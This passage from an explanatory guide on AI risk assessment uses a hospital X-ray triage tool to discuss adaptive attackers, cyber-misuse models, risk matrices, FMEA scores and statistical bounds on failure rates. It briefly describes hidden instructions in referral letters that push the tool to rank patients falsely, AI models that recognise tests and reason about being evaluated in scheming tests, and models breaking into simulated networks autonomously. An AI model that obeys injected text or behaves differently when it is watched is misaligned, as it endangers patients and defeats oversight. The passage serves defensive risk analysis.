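Attackers choose when and how to act, so a hospital can't estimate the likelihood of an attack by counting past attacks, as it can with scanner breakdowns.

**Attackers adapt.** Suppose the provider tests the X-ray tool with many hidden instructions, and 5% of them work. A doctor who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95²⁰), if each succeeds or fails independently. The doctor can then use that wording in every letter, so the 5% from the test greatly underestimates the success rate. Criminals also change their methods when defences or profits change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Clop ransomware group used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data, but now mostly just steals it.

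An attack can suddenly become easy enough for many more people to attempt. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how attackers went from using AI as an assistant to running autonomous agents in less than a year. An attack that once needed a skilled team may be absent from incident records only because few people could carry it out.

Many attackers can also use the same method. If a private clinic puts the doctor's sentence into its letter template, every patient it refers benefits. The number of attacks could rise from almost none to thousands within a week.

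Records of past attacks are incomplete because victims often don't report them and may not even notice them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures differ in what they cover, but reported losses are clearly only a small part of the total.

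### Estimating from the attacker's side

The team can consider the attacker's capability, effort, access and gain instead of counting past attacks. The doctor can write a convincing sentence with little effort, and every referral gives the doctor access. The gain is that a patient is seen sooner, although the doctor could lose the right to practise if caught. A clinic might gain more, because it could attract patients by getting them faster results.

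Quantitative misuse models turn these judgements into a chain:

expected harm a year = number of actors × attempts per actor × success rate × harm per success

Gain and effort mainly affect how many people try and how often. Capability and access mainly affect how often they succeed. Here is the chain for the referral letter, up to the number of successes, with invented figures:

| | Individual doctors | One clinic's letter template |
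|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 5 | 1 |
| Attempts by each a year | 4 | 2,000 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| False urgent ranks a year | 10 | 1,000 |

The last factor, harm per success, is hard to estimate because it depends on the others. Ten false urgent ranks a year would hardly delay anyone. If the tool normally flags 5,900 X-rays, another 1,000 would lengthen the urgent list by 17%. Each false rank would then do more harm, because the queue would already be longer. The clinic could therefore cause more than 100 times as much harm as the five doctors.

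### A published model of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues applied this chain to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by powerful states. They first estimated the harm without AI, then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

An attacker has to complete several steps, so the success rate is the product of the chances of success at each step. If an attack has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An AI that raises the chance at each step to 90% would raise the total to 59%. A modest improvement at every step can therefore nearly double the number of successful attacks.

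Nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts. They entered the estimates into a simulation that drew thousands of possible values, to show the uncertainty as well as the average.

With the best AI available in late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts increase the risk of getting caught.

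Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages even where they predicted little change. The falls may therefore be partly an artefact of the method.

The human and simulated experts also disagreed on the one scenario that both groups assessed. The humans expected a larger increase in total harm, and the two groups' estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The model is more useful for showing which assumption matters most and where experts disagree.

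Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula and add a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's service, less than 1 for restricted access, and can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. They chose these values for illustration. They give no figure for biological weapons because they found the evidence too limited.

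### Estimates go out of date

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reported that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. In April, a model had for the first time completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The new network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

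Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't measure how often a criminal using the public version would succeed against a hospital. Touzet and colleagues explain that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate.

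But this input changed greatly in eight months. A provider that rated a network attack as barely feasible in April, because it would take a skilled team, now has to reconsider that rating. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly told organisations to reassess their resilience.

A second evaluator, Irregular, also measured a large but uneven improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

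Experts can also overestimate what AI adds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Participants attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus over eight weeks in summer 2025. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. Experts had predicted 27%, and skilled forecasters had predicted 12%.

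The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with language models also tended to get further through the steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

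Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. The provider of the X-ray tool should therefore date every estimate of the risk of deliberate attack and record which AI models it assumed attackers could use. It can then revise the estimate as soon as a much stronger model comes out.

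## Scoring severity and likelihood

The hazard log for the X-ray tool could easily run to a hundred entries, and the provider can't deal with them all at once. Scoring severity and likelihood helps it decide which hazards to address first and which risks it can accept. The common scoring schemes use different factors, so the same hazard can rank near the top under one and near the bottom under another.

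### Splitting the probability of harm

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, shows the probability of harm as the product of two parts:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. For the X-ray tool, the hazardous situation is a patient with a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed. Of the 1,000 collapsed lungs a year, the tool misses 50, and the radiologist also misses 10 of those. Suppose that one in ten of these last patients suffers serious harm:

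| | Radiologists stay alert | Radiologists rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the tool | 50 | 50 |
| Missed by the radiologist too | 10 | 30 |
| P1, per X-ray | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| P2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Serious harm, per X-ray | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Serious harm, patients a year | 1 | 3 |

Separating P1 from P2 is useful because they require different experts and different controls. Engineers and radiologists can measure P1 in tests, while emergency doctors are better able to estimate P2. A better image model lowers P1, and a nurse who regularly checks the oxygen levels of waiting patients lowers P2.

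The team has to agree where P1 ends and P2 begins. If it counted every patient the tool misses as being in a hazardous situation, P1 would cover all 50 and P2 would be 1 in 50. The result would still be one patient a year. But an analyst who multiplied this 50 by the one in ten from the other convention would get five a year.

The calculation also leaves out the 40 patients whose collapsed lung the radiologist finds, but late. If the delay seriously harms one in 100 of them, that adds 0.4 seriously harmed patients a year, so the delay needs its own line in the log.

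### The risk matrix

Many teams choose a category for severity and another for probability, then look up the risk in a table. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces one from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C. Here it is with a row for each severity:

| | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | High | Medium |
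| Critical | High | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Marginal | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A matrix is quick to use and needs no exact figures, but it works only if everyone understands the categories the same way. One serious harm per 100,000 X-rays may seem "improbable" to an engineer thinking about a single image. The same rate may seem "occasional" to the hospital, which would see one a year. If the provider sells the tool to 50 similar hospitals, there will be about one harm a week, which sounds "frequent". The rating for a critical harm would then rise from low to high although the tool is the same. Each probability category therefore needs a number and a unit, such as "per hospital per year".

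Even with clear categories, a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent. The first is rated medium because the severity of each spill is negligible, and the second is rated high because its severity is at least marginal. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other leak.

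### Cox's results

Cox (2008) analysed such errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. If each row and column spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of almost 100.

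Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is a common pattern. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both scales, so it rates low. One with probability 0.1 and severity 0.65 rates medium. But the first is the greater risk, because multiplying probability by severity gives 0.14 for the first and 0.065 for the second. If probability and severity added up to 0.75 for every hazard on the list, as they do for these two, the matrix would get every comparison between a low and a medium risk backwards, while tossing a coin would get half of them right.

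Better colouring can't remove the problem entirely, because some cells in a risk matrix must mix larger and smaller risks. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that lines of equal risk on a chart of probability against severity are curved, while the cells have straight edges.

Cox therefore set three modest requirements. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small increase must not move a risk directly from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour at least at the extremes. For a three-colour 3×3 or 4×4 matrix, only one pattern meets all three. The bottom row and left column are green, the top right corner is red (one cell in the 3×3 matrix, four in the 4×4), and the rest is yellow.

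Few safety engineers would want that pattern. With three equal rows, the green bottom row includes a 30% chance of the worst possible harm. The military matrix rates an improbable catastrophe as medium, which breaks the rule but seems sensible when the catastrophe is a death. People also break the rules by accident. A review of oil industry papers in JPT found that most contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

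### Can a matrix still be useful?

Krisper wants to replace risk matrices with simulations of the range of possible losses. Cox recommends using the matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts many of the limitations of matrices but considers them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. Talbot also objects that Cox's analysis examines a poorly defined matrix in isolation from the inputs people use in practice. This is a fair defence of the discussion that a matrix prompts, but not of the ranking, because the matrix puts the fuel leaks in the wrong order even when everyone agrees on the inputs.

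*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment with 2,699 people, using invented flood risks. A matrix was not always better than a short text. People understood the matrix better when its scales were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, because those labels showed that each step was a fivefold increase. The participants were members of the public, but the managers who approve a hazard log may be no more familiar with such scales.

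Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, fix a different weakness, which arises when each severity category is assessed separately. In their weather example, a forecaster issues a yellow warning if a category of rain has at least a 10% chance. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse triggers the warning. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain does not, even though it has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain.

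Dividing a hazard's probability among severity categories can make the risk look smaller. One solution is to define each category as "this or worse", rate every category, and use the highest warning that results. A hazard log can use the same method. If a missed collapsed lung can lead to a longer hospital stay, lasting injury or death, the team should estimate the probability of "lasting injury or worse", which includes death.

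### Risk priority numbers

An FMEA team multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection to get a risk priority number. Each score traditionally runs from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the existing controls will probably not catch the problem.

Suppose the queue software occasionally deletes an X-ray, so that nobody reads it. The team gives this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, because a daily count of images normally reveals the loss. Another fault makes ranks arrive late, and staff have to sort the list by hand. The team scores it 4 on all three scales:

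- Deleted X-ray: 10 × 2 × 2 = 40
- Late ranks: 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The moderate problem now ranks above the one that could kill a patient. That ranking might be right if the moderate problem were vastly more common, but the scores can't establish that because they are ordinal. They give the order of the steps but not the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. If each step in occurrence meant ten times as many failures, going from 2 to 4 would mean 100 times as many, yet the priority number would only double.

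Krisper objects that the detection score can greatly reduce the risk priority number without reducing the hazard. Catching a failure in time does prevent harm, but a team can easily count that benefit twice. For example, an occurrence score based on the 10 collapsed lungs that both the tool and the radiologist miss already accounts for the radiologist's review. Giving a good detection score because a radiologist reads every image counts that review again.

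Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues add two practical objections in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026). They cite a study in which priority numbers varied tenfold even among experienced assessors. They also consider fixed limits hard to justify, because very different risks can share a number. A rule such as "act on everything above 100" would not require action on the deleted X-ray.

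They still use the numbers, but only to compare versions of the same process. They scored 44 ways proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy, could go wrong, first without checks on each patient's treatment plan and then with each of three kinds of check. The total score fell by 40.3% with checks based on the machine's log files, 34.7% with measurements and 8.5% with a second dose calculation. They do not claim that injuries would fall by the same percentages. This use is reasonable if the same people score every version on the same scales, though the percentages still depend on multiplying ordinal scores.

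The car industry manual AIAG-VDA replaced the priority number with an **action priority** table. The team looks up its three scores and finds a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity. Scores of 10, 2 and 7 multiply to 140, as do scores of 4, 7 and 5, but the table rates the first set high and the second medium. The table helps less with the deleted X-ray. It rates both that fault and the late ranks low, which corrects the reversed order but doesn't put the deadly failure first, so the provider should still review every entry with the highest severity separately.

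### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers using ISO 26262 rate three things: how badly a malfunction could injure people (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where it would matter (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for those involved to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). They add up the three ranks to find the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL:

| Sum | Level |
|---|---|
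| 10 | ASIL D, the strictest |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

Unexpected full braking on a busy motorway might be rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. Adding the ranks is easier to defend than multiplying them because, if each step stands for roughly the same factor, adding ranks amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities.

Under the scheme, engineers assume that the brakes could malfunction rather than estimating how likely that is, so they don't have to guess a failure rate for software that nobody has written yet. The scheme sets how carefully they must develop the brakes.

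The boundaries matter because a lower level can save a lot of money. According to Krisper, moving from ASIL D to C can halve the development effort. But the standard's examples for the exposure ranks describe E2 as situations that occur a few times a year for the great majority of drivers, and E3 as situations that occur once a month or more for an average driver, so a situation that occurs eight times a year fits neither. Engineers can also measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts, and the choice can change the rank.

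For the X-ray tool, exposure would be high because nearly three patients with a collapsed lung arrive each day. Controllability would depend on whether staff notice a wrong rank. The provider could not assume they usually do, given the experiments on over-reliance.

### Setting the rigour of software work

The US military makes a similar choice for software. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) uses a matrix of severity and probability for the system as a whole, but states that the probability of software failure "cannot be based on historical data" (quoted in a presentation from NDIA, a US defence industry association).

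Developers instead follow these steps, as another NDIA presentation sets them out:

1. They start with a hazard and its severity.
2. They decide how much control the software has over the hazard, using five categories that run from autonomous software to software with no effect on safety.
3. They combine control and severity into a criticality index.
4. The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the minimum analysis and testing the software needs.

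On paper, the X-ray tool has limited control because it only advises radiologists, but it needs more rigorous safety work if the hospital makes them read X-rays strictly in the order the tool ranks them.

The first NDIA presentation describes a way to check the choice of category. The analyst assumes that one piece of software in a fault tree always fails, then calculates how much more likely the harmful event becomes. In the X-ray tool's fault tree, if the image model always failed, the number of low-ranked collapsed lungs would rise from 50 a year to 200, because the language model would still catch 80% of the 1,000 cases. If the queue software always misplaced flagged images, all 1,000 would rank too low. The queue software therefore needs more rigorous work than the image model, even though it currently misplaces only about one flagged collapsed lung every ten years.

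Rigour does not guarantee a low failure rate. A team can document, review and test an image model thoroughly, and the model may still miss thin rims of air. The provider can measure how often a trained model fails on real X-rays, so it should use that evidence as well as the criticality index.

### Using severity scores to triage agent failures

Scores can also help sort problems found in a system that is already running. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried this on an unfinished AI system for checking company accounts. They ran it 220 times on invented invoices, bank statements and other documents, and automatic monitors reported 10,453 findings. The team used four severity levels adapted from MIL-STD-882E: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible.

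The software sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, which cut the number for human review by a factor of 43. But 220 of the 243 arose because the test setup counted hidden files as missing documents, and only the other 23 reflected the system's own behaviour.

One monitor produced 10,057 marginal findings, nearly all the findings in the study, because the system treated every document as an invoice. Each finding was minor, but the defect behind them helped make the system useless. The system reported none of the errors that the researchers had planted in 100 sets of documents. The researchers recognised the defect from the pattern of findings, but a reviewer who saw only the 243 critical ones would have missed it. A team that sorts findings by severity should therefore first group them by cause and score the cause.

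The researchers routed findings by severity alone. The method also includes probability and exposure, but they did not test these because a single simulated system gave them too little information to estimate either. They measured how much the scores reduced the amount of reviewing, but not whether experts would have sorted the findings the same way.

### Deciding what is acceptable

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is a separate step from scoring it. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The draft European standard prEN 18228 is stricter about the process. The text from iTeh Standards requires the provider to set objective criteria and take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which means accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. The contents list has separate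 processes for the criteria for residual risk and for overall residual risk. But the draft sets no acceptable levels, and a single level would probably not suit both an X-ray queue and software that screens job applicants.

This leaves the provider a lot of freedom, as two possible criteria for the X-ray tool show. The first compares the tool with the hospital's previous practice. Radiologists working alone find 95% of collapsed lungs and miss 50 a year, so five patients a year suffer serious harm, again assuming that one in ten missed cases leads to serious harm. If radiologists never overlook a flagged case, the tool reduces this to one patient, or to three if they rely on it too much, so it meets the first criterion either way. The second criterion allows at most two seriously harmed patients a year at each hospital, and the tool fails it if radiologists rely too much on the ranking.

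The comparison shows whether patients are better off, but it would let the provider ignore a cheap improvement. An absolute limit encourages further work, though a hospital might lose a useful tool that fails to meet it. The provider could apply both, and should choose the figures before seeing the test results. Otherwise it will be tempted to set the limit just above whatever the tool achieved.

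### Injuries and rights on one scale

*Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German technology association VDE, notes that the provider also needs criteria for when risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination or intrusion into privacy, are acceptable. It is hard to say whether the provider can score these risks on the same scale as injuries.

One argument for a common scale is that the provider has one budget and has to compare an unread X-ray with a leaked referral letter. If only injuries have numbers, managers may overlook everything else. Safety engineers have also long combined unlike losses. MIL-STD-882E, according to a third NDIA presentation, classes both a death and a financial loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic. Some interferences with rights are also clearly worse than others, depending on how many people they affect, how long they last and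 whether anyone can undo them.

The argument against a common scale is that it implies an exchange rate between harms. If a leaked letter scores 1 and a death scores 10,000, then 10,000 leaked letters are as bad as a death, and nobody can justify that particular number. A common scale also allows trade-offs that the law may not. Suppose a new version of the X-ray tool finds 30 more collapsed lungs in men each year but misses ten more in women. The total improves by 20, but the women still have a complaint about unequal treatment. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an interference with a right must be necessary and proportionate, and some rights, such as the prohibition of torture, allow no exceptions. Probability is also less informative for violations of rights, because a discriminatory rule may be certain to affect everyone in the group.

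The case against a single numerical scale is stronger. The provider needs to set priorities across both kinds of harm, but it can do so without adding them together. It can keep them in one hazard log, with a separate severity scale and acceptance criteria for rights, and use the same few levels of urgency for both. The provider could then require action before release for both a leaked letter and an unread X-ray, without claiming that they are equally bad. prEN 18228 also seems to support separate treatment, since its contents list includes a section specifically on acceptance criteria for interferences with fundamental rights.

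## What testing can show about the probability of failure

Tests can supply many of the probabilities in a hazard log, but the number of tests limits how low a failure rate the provider can claim. A thousand tests without a failure are weak evidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, because a system that failed exactly that often would have about a 90% chance of passing them all.

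### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every test, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After n tests without a failure, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. If p were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%. The probability that p is actually below this limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the provider knew before the test.

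Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Suppose the provider wants to make this claim about the software that puts flagged images in the queue. The tool flags about 5,900 X-rays a year, so testing the software on 30,000 real ones would take about five years. But a computer could generate and check 30,000 queue entries overnight.

One failure among the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim would take 47,000 tests. The software also has to be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If it misplaces one image in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it can misplace only about one in 285,000.

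The bound also helps in reading published results. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. That result is compatible with a rate of about one in 930. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At one in 930, a service with a million daily queries would have more than 1,000 failures a day.

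### How AI systems break the assumptions

**Independent tests.** The image model gives the same X-ray the same score every time, so running one X-ray 30,000 times counts as a single test. Near-copies add little more. If 3,000 patients supplied ten X-rays each, and the model got either all or none of a patient's images right, the provider would have only 3,000 independent tests and a bound of one in 1,000. A language model's answers can vary between runs, but testing it repeatedly on one referral letter shows only how often it fails on that letter.

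**Tests drawn from real use.** The failure rate in a test may differ from the rate in the hospital, because developers often write test cases themselves or select difficult ones. Models can also recognise tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of the model's work came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but in tests for scheming, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of runs, compared with 0.02% of real conversations.

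Pan and colleagues warn that evidence expires when the model, the documents it looks up or its tools change. A provider that retrains the image model every three months therefore can't simply reuse the old result. Usage also changes. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's life than between that model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

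A bound on the probability of failure depends on how reliably each result is judged. Few teams can read 30,000 long answers, so many use another model as a grader. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, n tests with no recorded failures support a bound of only 3.75/n. If it also wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, 30,000 tests will produce about 30 false alarms for people to check. People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* calculates its results under three definitions. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds answers where the model should have refused, and the third also adds gibberish. A provider should choose its definition before it sees the results.

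### Confidence intervals for subgroups

If a test does produce failures, a confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. In the earlier example, the X-ray tool missed 23 of 100 collapsed lungs on scanner B. A simple formula gives the margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points

The Wilson interval, a refinement that works better for small samples and rates near zero, gives these results:

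| Group | Cases | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 900 | 27 | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| Scanner B | 100 | 23 | 23% | 16% to 32% |
| Women over 75 on scanner B | 12 | 3 | 25% | 9% to 53% |

The intervals for the two scanners are far apart, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the size of the gap is uncertain, which affects the provider's decisions. The provider assumed a miss rate of 23% when it set the alarm level for scanner B's share of collapsed lungs at 15%. If the miss rate is 32%, the tool would reach the limit of 60 missed patients a year at a share of about 10%, which is scanner B's current share. A cautious provider would act now instead of waiting for the share to rise.

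Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. For the 12 women over 75, even a perfect result would prove little, since a tool that missed 22% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all 12. The provider should also choose its subgroups in advance. If it calculates 95% intervals for 20 subgroups, about one will probably exclude the true rate.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

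Engineers have long required aircraft control software to be far more reliable than one failure in 10,000. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would average 10 billion hours between failures, so engineers testing 10,000 copies around the clock would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

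Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program to reach the target. Even if the trend continued, the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version failed once in a million executions, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Engineers can detect strong dependence like this by testing, but they can't rule out weak dependence, because they would have to observe joint failures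 as rare as the system failures they want to exclude.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the reliability that engineers can justify, but not enough to validate ultrahigh dependability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

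The X-ray tool's reliability is easier to establish by testing than a flight computer's. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing could show that a system with one input a day meets their target, if each test took a tenth of a second. The X-ray tool receives about 11 images an hour, and a computer could process a year's images quickly, but finding out which images really show a collapsed lung is slow. The tool also has a less demanding target, because a radiologist and a nurse may still prevent harm after it fails. Bishop asks, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, whether the software itself needs such extreme reliability.

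### Adding evidence from outside the test

Bayesian inference lets engineers start with a belief based on design and code reviews, then update it with test results. Normally they must express that belief by assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. **Conservative Bayesian inference** lets them state only part of their belief and assumes the worst about the rest.

Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that the queue software contains no fault that could misplace an image. They don't know how likely a failure would be if they were wrong. Whatever they assume about that, after n clean tests the probability that the software misplaces the next image is at most:

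(1 − 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 2.718 × n)

With 30,000 tests, this is about one in 730,000. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in n uses, because testing could easily miss it and it could still do damage afterwards. Testing would probably have revealed a fault that causes failures much more often, and one that causes them much less often would matter less.

The result depends heavily on the reviewers' 90% confidence. If they were only 50% sure, the bound would be about one in 80,000. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) addresses how to check such judgements. The argument works for short, conventional programs, but nobody could reasonably be 90% sure that the image model never misses a collapsed lung.

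**Breaking the claim into parts** can reduce the number of tests needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses the pedestrian zero times, the second once and the third twice. To allow for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. Supporting the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

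The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. If thick fog blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 1,000, the car would fail nearly 100 times as often as estimated. The 1,000 test encounters would have about a 37% chance of including no such case.

A design with a simple backup can avoid this problem. Suppose a short, separate program checks that every flagged image is near the top of the queue. The provider has shown that the queue software misplaces at most one image in 10,000, and is 95% sure that the checker has no faults. Multiplying 1/10,000 by 5% gives at most a one in 200,000 chance that an image is misplaced and the checker misses it. This calculation allows for a faulty checker that fails every time the queue software does, so the provider doesn't have to assume that the two programs fail independently, only that its doubts about them are unrelated.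 *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how such a design reduces the calculation to simple arithmetic.

**Stress testing** focuses on conditions where failures are most likely. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this: running more tasks in less time, making the inputs harder, and making the environment worse, for example by causing tools to fail. The provider of the X-ray tool could test 300 small collapsed lungs instead of 3,000 randomly chosen ones. If the tool missed half of them, and small ones made up 10% of all cases at the hospital, these misses would add 5 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Without knowing the share of small ones, the provider could identify the weakness but not estimate its effect on the hospital's miss rate.

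### Forecasting rare outputs

Language models handle so many requests that failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers have therefore tried to extrapolate from small tests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each input, the probability p that the model produces a particular bad output. These estimates are informative even if the output never appears in the test. The researchers convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p). In the extreme tail, the score of the worst input rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of inputs.

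In one study, researchers used 900 inputs to forecast the highest probability of failure among 90,000 inputs, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is useful for spotting a problem but imprecise for a risk estimate, since with a forecast of one in 1,000, the true probability could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The researchers also drew both sets of inputs from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt.

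Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model fails on a given input after safety training has made the failure rare. Their method compares the model's word probabilities before and after the training:

1. They reverse the change in those probabilities, going past the original model until the failure is common.
2. They choose a point where the logarithm of the failure rate should still change in a nearly straight line.
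3. They count the failures there and use the probabilities of the failing answers to calculate the slope.
4. They follow the line back to the trained model.

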